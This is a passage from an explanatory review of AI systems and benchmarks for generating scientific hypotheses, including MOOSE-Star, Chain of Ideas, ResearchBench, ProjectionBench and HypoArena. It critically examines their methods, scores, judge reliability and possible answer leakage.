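Yang and Bing compared their method with brute-force sampling, in which a model writes many complete hypotheses from the background alone. They counted an attempt as successful if it scored at least 8 out of 12 on every part of the published hypothesis. Brute-force sampling succeeded in 2.09% of attempts for papers with one inspiration and 0.13% for papers with two. For papers with three, all 12,000 attempts failed.

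The success rate for writing one part from its true inspiration was about 50%, though an appendix gives 20% to 30% per attempt. This task is easier because the model is given the inspiration and has to match only one part.

A smaller test in the appendix, on 500 papers with three inspirations, allows a fairer comparison. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, 1.71% of the brute-force attempts succeeded, so the earlier zero depended partly on the judge. The three parts, attempted separately, succeeded 33.7%, 37.9% and 44.2% of the time. If the parts were independent, a model would get all three right about 5.6% of the time, roughly three times as often as brute force, but it would need the true inspirations. The method has a clearer advantage as a source of training data, because each successful part is useful by itself.

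Yang and Bing also compared the two methods on 109 test papers as the number of model calls grew. Success meant producing a hypothesis at least as good as MOOSE-Star's final one, which the model had written from the true inspirations. Brute force levelled off at a 38.5% success rate after about 9,500 attempts per paper, while MOOSE-Star reached 100% after about 6,000 calls. Given how success was defined, MOOSE-Star was bound to reach 100% once its search had found all the true inspirations.

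The brute-force results are more informative on their own. Success fell from about 53% with one inspiration to 37% with two and 8% with three. Some of this decline may come from the comparison, since MOOSE-Star received more help on papers with more inspirations, but the decline is consistent with the view that unguided sampling works poorly when a hypothesis must combine several ideas.

In a further test on 200 cases from October 2025, the whole process was far from reliable. The true inspiration was among the first 50 papers proposed in only 28% of cases. The trained model then scored at least 8 in 0.5% of all cases, and GPT-5.4 in 16%, even though both were given the true inspiration and didn't have to pick it out of the 50.

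### Does training on published papers only teach imitation?

Rewarding a model for reconstructing what scientists wrote, as MOOSE-Star's training does, may not make its ideas more conventional. *Structure Liberates* (2026) found that models trained on lines of reasoning leading to a real paper's contribution produced more diverse and more novel output than models trained to explore freely. The suggested reason is that real papers differ widely from one another, whereas the examples of free exploration all came from one teacher model and had similar patterns. Since both groups learned by imitation, the result mainly supports imitating a varied set of scientists rather than a single model.

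*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) checked generated scientific laws against later papers and found a clear trade-off between novelty and predictive accuracy. This kind of check measures whether later evidence supports a law, so a law can do well without resembling any particular paper. Yang and Bing did not test any new hypotheses in a laboratory.

There is a little evidence that systems that match published hypotheses more closely also produce better ideas. In the tests by Babaei and colleagues, their own system came closest to the published hypotheses and also got the highest overall ratings in expert evaluation. But the tests included only a few systems, and they don't show that training a model to match more closely would improve its other ideas.

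### MOOSE-Copilot: letting a scientist steer

*MOOSE-Copilot* (An and Yang, 2026) combines MOOSE-Chem and MOOSE-Chem2 in a web interface that requires no programming. A scientist enters a research question and can add a survey and a collection of papers. The hypotheses appear as a growing tree, with a separate list ranked by the model's own scores. The scientist can suggest a starting direction, choose which hypothesis to develop, and comment on the results. A rough idea can go to MOOSE-Chem2 for more detail, and a detailed one can go back to MOOSE-Chem for new inspirations.

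An and Yang measured recall of the published details on the same 51 papers. MOOSE-Chem alone reached 11.4%, and a suggested starting direction raised this to 15.4%. Recall was 12.7% when the program then chose which hypothesis to pass to MOOSE-Chem2, and 18.3% when a simulated expert chose. Four rounds of strong feedback from the simulated expert raised recall to 27.0%, whereas rounds of ordinary feedback after the first made little difference.

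The simulated expert was a language model that could see the published hypothesis but was instructed not to reveal it. An and Yang therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what human guidance could achieve. They did not test the system with human users.

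## Chain of Ideas: asking for the next step in a line of papers

Chain of Ideas works from the line of research that a problem belongs to, whereas MOOSE-Chem searches outside the problem for something that could help solve it. Chain of Ideas finds a few papers that each build on the one before, arranges them from oldest to newest, and asks a language model what should come next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Chain of Ideas* and test it on topics in AI research. Their 2024 preprint of the same name describes the same method but compares it with fewer rival systems and reports somewhat different scores.

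Li and colleagues designed the system to fix a weakness of ordinary retrieval, which puts loosely related papers in the prompt. In their example, a model asked to improve problem-solving by language models combined "graph of thoughts", a way of prompting, with GraphGPT, a method that involves training a neural network on graphs. The two don't fit together in any obvious way. Li and colleagues argue that human researchers can see which problems remain because they trace how a field developed.

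### Building the chain

The user supplies only a topic. GPT-4o does most of the work, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini reads the full papers.

1. The model writes several search queries, one for the whole topic and others for particular aspects of it. Each query starts a separate chain, and the main tests use three.
2. The program runs each query on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes the top result as the "anchor" paper.
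3. To go forward in time, the program collects papers that cite the anchor and compares their embeddings with that of the topic and the anchor's abstract combined. It adds the closest paper to the chain and repeats the search from there. It stops at the length limit, or when the model finds no worthwhile follow-up.
4. To go backward, the model reads the anchor and picks out references that its authors built on, used for comparison, or cited as work on the same topic. It adds the most relevant one and repeats. It stops at the length limit, when no reference is relevant, or on reaching a paper with over 1,000 citations, which Li and colleagues consider a milestone and a good place to begin.
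5. The model summarises each paper's idea, limitations and experiments, and defines its "entities", such as datasets and models.
6. The model then describes how each paper in the chain led to the next.

The two directions use different methods because a paper has a limited number of references, but thousands of later papers may cite it, and having a model read them all would be expensive.

The forward walk is a similarity search. Yang and colleagues avoided this method in MOOSE-Chem because it tends to find papers already linked to the problem. That tendency matters less here, since the aim is to continue a line of work. But a chain can follow only one paper each time the line branches, so it leaves out most of the work in a busy field.

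Li and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the 213 papers in 50 chains, and it placed about 30% of them outside the topic's field. They take this as a sign that the system could support interdisciplinary ideas. But some of these papers may be there because the chains drifted off topic, since the relevance check accepts any paper with "reference value" for the topic.

### From the chain to an idea

The model first predicts a future direction for the research. The prompt lists three ways to do this: look for situations where a method struggles, borrow a solution from another problem or field, or modify part of an existing approach. The model next writes the motivation for a new idea, what is new about it and how it would work, and then states the idea in full. The prompts also include warnings against "unfamiliar information" and concepts from "uncertain fields". These may prevent some nonsense,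 but they conflict with the suggestion to borrow from other problems or fields.

The program then checks whether the idea is new. It retrieves related papers, and a model decides whether the idea is essentially the same as any of them. If it is, the generator tries again, with the rejected idea in the prompt as an example to avoid. SciMON used a similarity threshold instead, and an idea could pass it if more parts were added. Adding parts should be less likely to work with a model that reads the papers, though the model can compare the idea only with papers the search returns.

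Each chain produces one idea. The model compares these ideas in pairs, and the one that wins most often becomes the final output. The system also drafts an experiment to test it, then reviews and revises the draft once. The whole process costs at least $0.50 per idea.

### The paper's example

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with their own subject, using language models to generate research ideas without human participation. The chain has five papers:

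1. Kim and colleagues (2021) generate molecules with a neural network.
2. Boiko and colleagues (2023) use language models to design and carry out scientific experiments.
3. The MOOSE paper generates social science hypotheses.
4. The ResearchAgent paper, which is the anchor, generates and refines research ideas.
5. Si and colleagues (2024) compare ideas from language models with ideas from more than 100 researchers.

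In the model's output, the first step goes from generating molecules to automating research, the second moves towards forming hypotheses, the third extends from hypotheses to research ideas, and the last turns to testing whether the ideas are good. The model then predicts that researchers will use evolutionary algorithms to make generated ideas more novel and diverse.

In the final idea, "EvoResearchAgent", a language model writes initial ideas, and automatic measures score their novelty and diversity. The program selects the best, combines pairs of them ("crossover"), makes small changes ("mutation"), and repeats the cycle.

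This is a sensible proposal, but most of the chain seems to have contributed little to it. The motivation cites the last two papers in the chain, Si and colleagues on the lack of diversity in generated ideas and ResearchAgent on the need for a more systematic approach. The first step in the chain is more a change of subject than an advance on earlier work.

Other researchers did build similar systems. MOOSE-Chem, also from 2024, mutates and recombines hypotheses, and Co-Scientist, a later system that *SciAtlas* (2026) lists among its baselines, "evolves" them. So the prediction was reasonable, but it was also fairly easy, since evolutionary search is a standard technique used on many kinds of problems. A single example chosen by the system's developers also doesn't show how often its predictions are this good.

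### ResearchAgent, the main rival

Jinheon Baek and colleagues introduced the anchor system in *ResearchAgent* (2024). The system starts from one core paper and adds papers linked to it in an academic graph. It also draws on a store of entities (concepts extracted from many papers), so it can bring in a relevant concept that none of the linked papers mentions. The model then identifies a problem, develops a method and designs an experiment. Several "reviewing agents", which are also language models, criticise each part, and the system revises it. In the conference version, *ResearchAgent* (2025), the review criteria come from human judgments.

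ResearchAgent and Chain of Ideas both use citations, but ResearchAgent groups the linked papers around the core paper without ordering them. Li and colleagues think this exposes the model to too much irrelevant work.

### A contest against the published idea

For the test, ten AI researchers picked papers that interested them from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a popular list of new AI research. The papers all appeared between 1 August and 15 September 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o extracted a topic from each paper, and the researchers checked it. This gave 50 topics, five per researcher.

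Each system received a topic and wrote an idea. The preprint compares Chain of Ideas with plain retrieval, ResearchAgent, GPT-Researcher (a program that plans and searches before it writes) and the idea-writing part of the AI Scientist (a system designed to produce whole papers). All used GPT-4o and the same search engine. The published version adds SciAgents and the AI-Researcher system from the study by Si and colleagues to the comparison.

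The comparison also included the published paper's own idea, which GPT-4o had summarized in the same format and without any results. In what Li and colleagues call the Idea Arena, a judge sees two ideas on the same topic and chooses the better one, or a tie, on each of five criteria (novelty, significance, clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness). GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The ten researchers also judged ideas on their own topics, without being told which system had produced them.

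The scores measure which ideas the judges preferred, not rediscovery, because nobody checked whether a generated idea resembled the published one. A system that reproduced the published idea exactly would probably only tie with it, and a completely different idea could win.

The novelty check works against rediscovery. If the system generated the published idea and the search returned the published paper, the model would reject the idea as a copy and write a different one.

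### Elo scores

Li and colleagues turned the wins, losses and ties into Elo scores, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. On the usual scale, a player who is D points ahead should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points, counting a tie as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings go up when a player does better than predicted and down when it does worse. Only the differences matter, and adding or removing entrants can change everyone's rating.

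The table shows each system's average over the five criteria.

| Entrant | Experts, preprint | Experts, published version | GPT-4o, preprint | GPT-4o, published version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published paper | 1100 | 1116 | 1115 | 1130 |
| Chain of Ideas | 1085 | 1102 | 1107 | 1129 |
| Plain retrieval | 1029 | 1037 | 950 | 952 |
| GPT-Researcher | 992 | 1009 | 999 | 1019 |
| AI-Researcher | – | 1004 | – | 1095 |
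| ResearchAgent | 980 | 994 | 995 | 1017 |
| SciAgents | – | 934 | – | 836 |
| AI Scientist | 812 | 804 | 833 | 822 |

In the preprint, Chain of Ideas led the next automated system by 108 rating points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 56 with the experts. By the formula, it would win about 65% and 58% of the points available in head-to-head comparisons. In the published version, it led by 34 with the model judge and 65 with the experts, or about 55% and 59%. Li and colleagues name GPT-Researcher as the runner-up in the model judge's ranking, but AI-Researcher was second by their own scores.

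The experts ranked plain retrieval, the simplest of the automated systems, second among them. GPT-4o ranked it well below more elaborate systems such as ResearchAgent. Some of the competing systems may have been at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Scientist normally starts from working code, and ResearchAgent needs a core paper, not just a topic.

### How much to trust the judges

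GPT-4o and the experts agreed on the winner 70.8% of the time in the preprint and 74.9% in the published version. Agreement was lowest on novelty, at 66.5% and 70.7%. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time if there were no ties. Nearly everything beat the AI Scientist, and these easy matches raise the overall figure. Only one expert judged each pair, so the test can't measure how often two experts would have agreed.

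GPT-4o's scores may also favor Chain of Ideas because the system picks its final idea from three candidates using the same kind of pairwise comparison that the Idea Arena uses to score it. The effect is probably modest, because Li and colleagues found only small differences between versions with one to four chains. The expert scores are better evidence in any case.

The experts rated the generated ideas above the published ones for novelty (1100 against 1075 in the preprint) and significance (1103 against 1071). But the experts had chosen the published papers themselves and could probably recognise their ideas, which may have made those ideas seem less new.

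The published ideas scored clearly higher on feasibility than those from Chain of Ideas, by 1127 to 1065 with the expert judges and 1165 to 1021 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also put plain retrieval two points above Chain of Ideas here. The experiment designs showed the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the extensive testing behind the published ideas and list feasibility as a main limitation of the system. The judges saw no results, so they must have been reacting to the ideas themselves, which the original researchers had probably revised to fit what worked.

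All the topics were in AI. As evidence that the system also works in other sciences, Li and colleagues include an idea about room-temperature superconductivity. The text begins with a recognisable proposal for layered materials, but soon turns into strings like "unique engineering regiment sounding stepwise compelled directives" and stays incoherent to the end. This example shows a failure of the system, or at least of the model that wrote the text.

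### How much does the chain contribute?

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and had GPT-4o compare each reduced version with the full one in 50 matches. A win earns two points and a tie earns one, so a reduced version that is as good as the full system should score 50.

| Version | Novelty | Feasibility | Average of five criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50 | 50 | 50 |
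| Without the chain | 41 | 49 | 42.4 |
| Without the predicted trend | 40 | 53 | 46.2 |
| Without the entity definitions | 46 | 47 | 45.4 |

Removing the chain lowered the score the most, but a score of 42.4 means the full system won only about eight more matches than it lost. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in 50 matches.

The published version also compares simpler methods against the full system. Plain retrieval scored 17.8, chain-of-thought prompting 8.8, and the two together 29.4. The version without a chain did far better than any of these because it kept most of the other parts of the pipeline. So most of the full system's advantage over plain retrieval seems to come from those parts, which include the detailed summaries, the predicted trend and the selection among candidates.

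Chain length had a clearer effect. Ideas improved substantially when Li and colleagues replaced five unordered papers with a chain of at most three. Further gains were smaller as the maximum length rose to five, where quality levelled off. Li and colleagues conclude that understanding how a field developed matters more than the number of papers. This is plausible, but the chain changes which papers the model sees as well as their order. A fairer test would give the model a chain's papers in random order, without the descriptions of how each led to the next.

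### Could the system see the real paper?

GPT-4o could not have learned the test papers' ideas in training, but the search engine could still have found them. Li and colleagues don't mention any date limit on the search. The chain in their worked example ends with Si and colleagues' September 2024 study, so the search reached papers as new as those in the test.

A query based on a paper's topic is quite likely to return that paper. If that paper entered the chain, the system would propose a step beyond the published idea, and its proposal would then be compared with that idea, which could make the proposal look more novel. This is a bigger problem for the comparison with published papers than for the ranking of automated systems, because the rival systems used the same search engine. But Chain of Ideas might benefit more than the others because it is designed to follow citations towards the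 newest work.

In a later test, Chain of Ideas apparently found the paper whose idea it was competing with. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs of Research*, ran the system on topics from 50 conference papers published in 2025. They print the results for one, *AbGen*, which is about how well language models design ablation studies. Chain of Ideas proposed "AbGen-XAI+", which Gao and colleagues describe as an extension of AbGen and another benchmark in the chain.

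A date limit is easy to apply. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), for example, every system starts with the titles and abstracts of the same five papers, all available before a set date.

### Later tests of chains, graphs and trees

Gao and colleagues also tested whether showing a model the links between papers helps when the papers themselves stay the same. For each target paper, they collected earlier references and labelled the links between them, recording, for example, which paper built on which and where the target paper cited each one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 498 of these sets to write the target paper's idea.

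A different language model, from DeepSeek, rated the trained model's results above those of Chain of Ideas on 40 of the 50 papers, even though Chain of Ideas used the much larger GPT-4o. Chain of Ideas won more often on novelty (44% to 32%) but lost on feasibility (6% to 78%).

The labels accounted for little of this success. Out of 40 possible points, the untrained model scored 14.12, a model trained on the same references without labels scored 22.46, and one trained with the labels scored 23.42. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from training on the papers without labels. Gao and colleagues also measured how close the best of ten generated ideas came to the published one. The three versions scored 0.926, 0.928 and 0.929, where 1 means identical embeddings. This measure hardly separates good ideas from bad ones, but it provides no evidence that citation structure brings a model much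 closer to the published idea.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, think a single chain is too narrow. Their system in *Tree-of-Ideas* starts from a recent paper and follows its references back through several branches. At each link, a model records what the later paper improved and which problems it left open. The system then looks for a problem that recurs in several branches, or a method in one branch that could solve a problem in another. It drops any direction supported by only one branch.

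One of their examples concerns diffusion models, which learn to create data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. Two branches of research had improved the reversal, but both kept a fixed recipe for adding the noise, so the system proposed learning the recipe from data. Li, Yang and colleagues say a system following only one branch would have missed this. That seems doubtful, since each branch uses the fixed recipe, though seeing it in both is a better reason to question it.

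Another team compared its system with Chain of Ideas and others on six AI topics, with five ideas per topic. All the systems used the same DeepSeek model and the same body of literature. Three language models and five researchers scored the ideas out of 10.

| Source of ideas | Language models | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published papers | 6.29 | 6.55 |
| Tree-of-Ideas | 6.27 | 6.62 |
| ResearchAgent | 5.36 | 6.06 |
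| Chain of Ideas | 5.25 | 6.71 |
| Plain retrieval | 5.21 | 6.00 |

The language models rated Chain of Ideas about the same as plain retrieval, but the researchers rated it highest of all. The abstract reports only the language models' scores. With five raters and six topics, the difference between 6.71 and 6.62 means little, but the researchers' clear preference for Chain of Ideas over plain retrieval agrees with the expert scores in the original test.

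Li, Yang and colleagues also tested their system with less structure. Language models scored it 4.77 with only the recent papers, 5.85 with a single chain behind each, and 6.27 with the full tree, so the chain helped more than the extra branches. Removing the notes on unsolved problems while keeping the tree lowered the score to 5.55, below the single-chain version that still had them. A record of what remains unsolved may therefore be more useful than arranging the papers in a tree instead of a chain. However, one of the five criteria was how well an idea is grounded in earlier work, which favours systems that give the model an explicit history. That criterion accounted for much of the difference.

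Other successors focus on how papers relate to one another. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) trains a model to identify the role of each paper in a set and the links between the papers before it proposes anything. The system in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) extracts a network of concepts from the literature, checks each change to an idea against that network, and records which changes it accepts and rejects.

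All of these systems work from published papers, which give a tidied account of how an idea developed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that existing systems capture only part of the reasoning that takes a researcher from one version of an idea to the next. A chain of papers may show that one method followed another, but not what the researchers tried in between or why they gave it up.

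## Later benchmarks: more disciplines, less information, several right answers

In the tests of MOOSE-Chem and Chain of Ideas, the model started from a question or topic taken from a finished paper, and a well-aimed question can leave the model less to work out. Three later benchmarks cover more subjects, vary how much information the model gets, or allow for more than one good answer.

### ResearchBench: papers from 12 disciplines

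*ResearchBench* applies the three tasks from MOOSE-Chem (finding inspirations, writing a hypothesis from them and ranking the results) to 1,386 papers published since the start of 2024 in *Nature*, *Science* and journals of similar standing. The papers cover 12 disciplines, including law, business and mathematics, and 113 of them are in chemistry.

Chemists took apart the papers for MOOSE-Chem's benchmark by hand. Here a language model does it. It writes the research question, a survey of existing methods and the hypothesis, and revises each of them. Finding the inspirations takes more steps:

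1. The model reads the whole paper and names cited works that may have supplied its key ideas.
2. The program looks up their abstracts.
3. A second prompt checks that the hypothesis needs each inspiration and that none repeats another. If one fails, the model looks again.
4. A third prompt checks that the question, survey and inspirations together cover everything in the hypothesis. If not, the model looks for more.

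Five PhD students in physics, chemistry, materials science and astronomy checked the extraction against the original text of 62 papers. They found five serious errors, three in the inspirations and two in the hypotheses, and six minor errors in the research questions. The extraction was right for 92% of the papers if only serious errors count, and 82% if all do. Nobody checked papers from the other eight disciplines. The students were asked whether the research question was correct, but not whether it revealed part of the answer.

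One printed example suggests that it can. The target paper proposes a film that absorbs terahertz radiation, made from a grating of an aluminium, copper and iron alloy on gold. According to its title and abstract, the film is tunable, sensitive and easy to make, and it absorbs in three bands. The extracted question asks how to design a terahertz absorber with the same properties, except that it specifies several bands instead of three. The model still has to find the alloy and the grating, but the question already gives most of the properties that the paper reports for the film.

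### Scores by task and field

For each target paper, the model narrows about 75 candidate papers down to three. Two or three of the candidates are true inspirations. The rest come in three groups of 25: papers that the target cites or that have similar titles, other papers from the same discipline, and papers from different disciplines.

To test hypothesis writing, the researchers give the model the true inspirations, and an LLM judge gives the resulting hypothesis a Matched Score. To test ranking, they have the model compare the published hypothesis with 15 generated hypotheses, five based on wrong inspirations and ten on only some of the true inspirations. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

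| Field | True inspirations in the top 3 | Matched Score, as % of the maximum | Published hypothesis preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy science | 75% | 53% | 61% |
| Business | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Earth science | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| Chemistry | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Environmental science | 45% | 53% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Cell biology | 39% | 55% | 61% |
| Law | 39% | 54% | 61% |
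| Biology | 39% | 55% | 64% |
| Astronomy | 39% | 53% | 52% |
| Materials science | 38% | 54% | 62% |
| Physics | 35% | 54% | 61% |
| All papers | 46% | 53% | 60% |

Chemistry scores are close to the average on all three tasks, so the earlier focus on chemistry probably didn't make models look unusually good or bad. On retrieval, every model except the smallest did far better in energy science and business than in the other fields, so the reason probably lies in the papers rather than in GPT-4o's knowledge.

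GPT-4o's 46% is about 11 times what random choice would achieve, but much of that advantage comes from ruling out papers on other subjects. After the first round of selection, it had kept 55% of the closest wrong papers, 10% of those from the same discipline and 2% of those from elsewhere. Discarding the two more distant groups and then picking three papers at random would find about 11% of the true inspirations, and GPT-4o found about four times as many.

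In MOOSE-Chem's test, GPT-4o kept 61% of the true inspirations when it cut 300 papers down to three. The ResearchBench figure for chemistry is lower even though the collection is a quarter of the size, most likely because a third of the wrong papers are close to the topic. Errors in the automatic extraction may also contribute. The researchers examined 100 retrieval errors and attributed 56 to the model judging papers by overlap in the title or abstract. In another 23, the model missed useful papers from other disciplines because they used different terms.

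On hypothesis writing, 53% of the maximum is a Matched Score of 2.7 out of 5, or between one and two key points used correctly. Qwen Plus scored highest, at 2.9. These scores may be too high, as GPT-4o's were for MOOSE-Chem. The researchers examined 100 weak hypotheses and found that in 52 of them, the model had left out important information from the background or inspirations it had been given.

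The models differed most on ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the published hypothesis 82% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 81%, but seven of the 11 models scored below the 50% expected by chance. Many favoured whichever hypothesis came first. GPT-4o reversed its choice on 61.5% of pairs when the order of the two hypotheses changed, and Llama 3.1 8B on 92%.

### Are language models "research hypothesis mines"?

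Based on these results, the paper describes language models as "research hypothesis mines". In this comparison, a stronger model is a richer mine, and more computing power means more miners. The paper also argues that the three tasks are "sufficient", so a model that solved all of them perfectly would also solve the problem of finding hypotheses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had called the tasks only "near-sufficient" in their preprint.

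Even if that is right, it applies only to perfect solutions, and errors build up from one task to the next. For a paper with two inspirations, GPT-4o would have both among its three choices only about 21% of the time, if finding one is independent of finding the other. The hypothesis it then wrote would usually miss part of the published one. ResearchBench tests each task separately and supplies the right inspirations for the second task, so it doesn't measure how often the whole process works.

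The ranking results are more encouraging for the best models. With GPT-4o's accuracy, about six of the 15 rivals would rank above the published hypothesis, leaving it around seventh out of 16. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, about three would, and a scientist who read the top four or five would have a fair chance of seeing it. But among 150 hypotheses, roughly the number MOOSE-Chem wrote per question, the same accuracy would leave about 27 rivals above the published one.

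The paper's own conclusion is more cautious and fits the results better. It calls composition and ranking "only moderate" and says that fixing these weaknesses *could* turn models into hypothesis mines. All 12 models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better, especially at ranking, where scores rose most with model size and better training.

### ProjectionBench: how much the question gives away

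If a research question contains part of the answer, a good score is partly a credit to whoever wrote the question. Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026), in *ProjectionBench*, come closest to measuring this. They took 45 papers from March 2026, found with the search terms "bioactive materials", "mechanical materials" and "nanomaterials", and had GPT-5 extract the parts of each study. The models under test had no internet access and had to predict the main result in one sentence, at three stages:

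1. The model gets a topic of a few words and a research question of fewer than ten. Lew and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep leading details out of the question.
2. The prompt adds the null hypothesis, a statement that the effect under study doesn't exist.
3. The prompt adds the experimental procedure, without results.

This task differs slightly from proposing a hypothesis, because the model predicts what a study found. By the third stage, it no longer has to come up with the idea.

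GPT-5 also grades the predictions. It breaks the real and predicted results into simple claims, such as "treatment A increases stiffness", and rates each pair as agreeing (1), unrelated (0) or contradictory (−1). A program then uses these ratings to calculate an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. The score combines precision, which falls when the prediction contradicts the paper, with recall, which falls when the prediction leaves out the paper's claims.

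| Model | Topic and question | With null hypothesis | With procedure as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Given only the topic and the question, the models reached 75% to 88% of the score they got with all the information. Then adding the null hypothesis raised scores by 0.11 to 0.19. Adding the procedure changed the average by less than 0.02 in either direction, which is far too small to be meaningful with 45 papers that vary so much in difficulty.

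The null hypothesis helps a model because it includes the variables that the researchers changed and measured. It is a statement that there was no effect, but the model can guess that a published study probably found one and predict the opposite. The model may then only have to work out the direction of the effect, which in materials science is usually an improvement, because treatments that improve nothing are rarely published.

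One of the test papers compares two treatments for plant fibres in a plastic, a natural potash salt and the conventional sodium hydroxide. It found that potash made the material significantly stiffer and more stable when heated. Given only the topic and question, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be "comparable to modestly superior" and that there would be an optimum level of treatment, which the paper doesn't report. It scored 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that potash would give better thermal stability but sodium hydroxide would give better strength, and scored 0. Both models wrote about potash, so the topic or question almost certainly named it, in which case the prompt already contained the inventive part of the study, the idea of trying potash.

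The example also shows how lenient the grading can be. Given all the information, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be "comparable to or slightly better than" sodium hydroxide. It got a perfect score, although the paper's main finding was a significant improvement. The grading is also lenient because GPT-5 sees the paper's claims while it extracts matching ones from the prediction, and its instructions are to do its best to find a match. Lew and colleagues checked the grader by feeding it claims drawn from larger and larger parts of each paper, and the scores rose as expected. They didn't compare its ratings with human experts' ratings, and they acknowledge that GPT-5 may favour models from its own family.

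So the 75% to 88% reflects what the question supplies, what the model already knew about the field, and whatever a safe guess would score. Running the test with the topic but no question, and again with a stock answer such as "the new treatment improves the properties", would help separate these.

The choice of papers is also a problem. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on the bioactive papers when given minimal information, but only 0.77 when given all the information. Lew and colleagues think that models may know this field better. But several of the 15 papers appear to be reviews, including a "narrative review" of low-protein foods and a survey of "current trends" in food safety. A review has no experiment to predict, and a model may already know much of what the review summarises. The mechanical materials papers also include a medical study, on when to perform tracheostomies on patients on mechanical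 ventilation.

### HypoArena: no question and no single answer

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, give the model no research question. In their benchmark, HypoArena, the model reads a few pages of facts and proposes what might explain them or what would be worth testing. Given sudden server errors and scraps of log files, for example, it might suggest a memory leak or two programs blocking each other.

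The 988 cases come from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and from company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. Their authors wrote all of these after reaching a conclusion, so Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reconstruct what someone could have known beforehand. For research papers, GPT-5.4 combines facts from the paper with earlier literature. For the other documents, it keeps details such as times and measurements but removes the verdicts and statements of cause. A separate step checks for leaks of the original hypothesis and sends the text back if it finds any.

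Experts reviewed 60 cases from three of the six fields, and 92% met all four criteria. In every case, they thought the facts could lead to plausible hypotheses other than the original one. In biomedicine, only 80% passed, mostly because some cases left out necessary background. The model that chose the facts had read the conclusion, so its choices may hint at it, and this subtler leak is harder to rule out.

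Since there are several reasonable answers, HypoArena doesn't score a hypothesis by its resemblance to the original:

1. A judge model, Seed 2.0 Pro, sees the facts and the answers from two competitors.
2. It decides which is better, and whether by a little or a lot, or calls a tie. The criteria include how well an answer fits the facts, how much insight it shows and how well it is supported. Where several hypotheses are allowed, the judge also considers how varied and useful they are.
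3. It judges the pair again in the opposite order, and the program averages the two verdicts.
4. A statistical model turns all the results into ratings, much like the Elo scores for Chain of Ideas.

The original hypothesis, entered anonymously, came fourth out of 16 with a rating of 1591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1653) and GPT-5.4 (1631). Its rank varied considerably between fields.

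| Field | Cases | Place of the original hypothesis, out of 16 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 244 | 6th | GPT-5.4 |
| Machine learning | 218 | 6th | GPT-5.4 |
| Social science | 163 | 9th | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | 4th | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Computer failures | 146 | 4th | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Accident investigation | 103 | 2nd | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the original does better in fields with established procedures than in those that allow many lines of analysis. The original may also have had better evidence, because in the three non-scientific fields its supporting evidence comes from the finished report, while the models had only the reconstructed facts.

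The judge compares written arguments without information about which hypothesis turned out to be right, so the table doesn't show that models have better scientific ideas than scientists. The judge may also favour detail and confident wording, as GPT-4o seemed to when it rated hypotheses for MOOSE-Chem.

Even the same judge ranked the original hypotheses differently when Zhong and colleagues changed the method. They also had it score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and they added a second set of answers for which the models could use 12 analytical techniques, such as listing competing hypotheses. The original hypotheses had the highest average score of the 31 entries, 4.85, but came eighth when the judge compared the same 31 directly. Their lead in the separate scores came from the non-scientific fields. In the sciences, the best models equalled or beat them.

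Zhong and colleagues trust the direct comparisons more than the separate scores because the scores bunch together, with at least 95% of those in the sciences at 4 or above. This bunching is a weakness, but a wider spread doesn't make a ranking more accurate. They also calculate that the comparisons spread the models out 430 to 725 times as much as the scores do, but this means little because the two scales use different units.

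The judge's agreement with experts is better evidence of its reliability. Experts and the judge each evaluated 1,500 pairs of answers, and their rankings of the competitors had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53, which means they ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs of competitors differently. The machine learning papers offer another small check because they include both accepted and rejected conference submissions, and the original hypotheses from accepted papers rated 47 points higher than those from rejected ones.

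HypoArena avoids penalising a good idea for being different from the published one, but its results depend on a judge's taste. *HypoSpace* avoids both problems by using artificial tasks, such as working out which of several variables cause which, where a program can check every valid answer. But these tasks are much simpler than the problems in a real laboratory.

### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

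A well-known microbiology case involving Google's Co-Scientist raises the same issue of how much the question and its background reveal about the answer. Co-Scientist divides the work of proposing and criticising hypotheses among specialised agents. According to a feature in Nature, all six agents ran on Gemini 2.0, so this report counts the system as single-model prompting.

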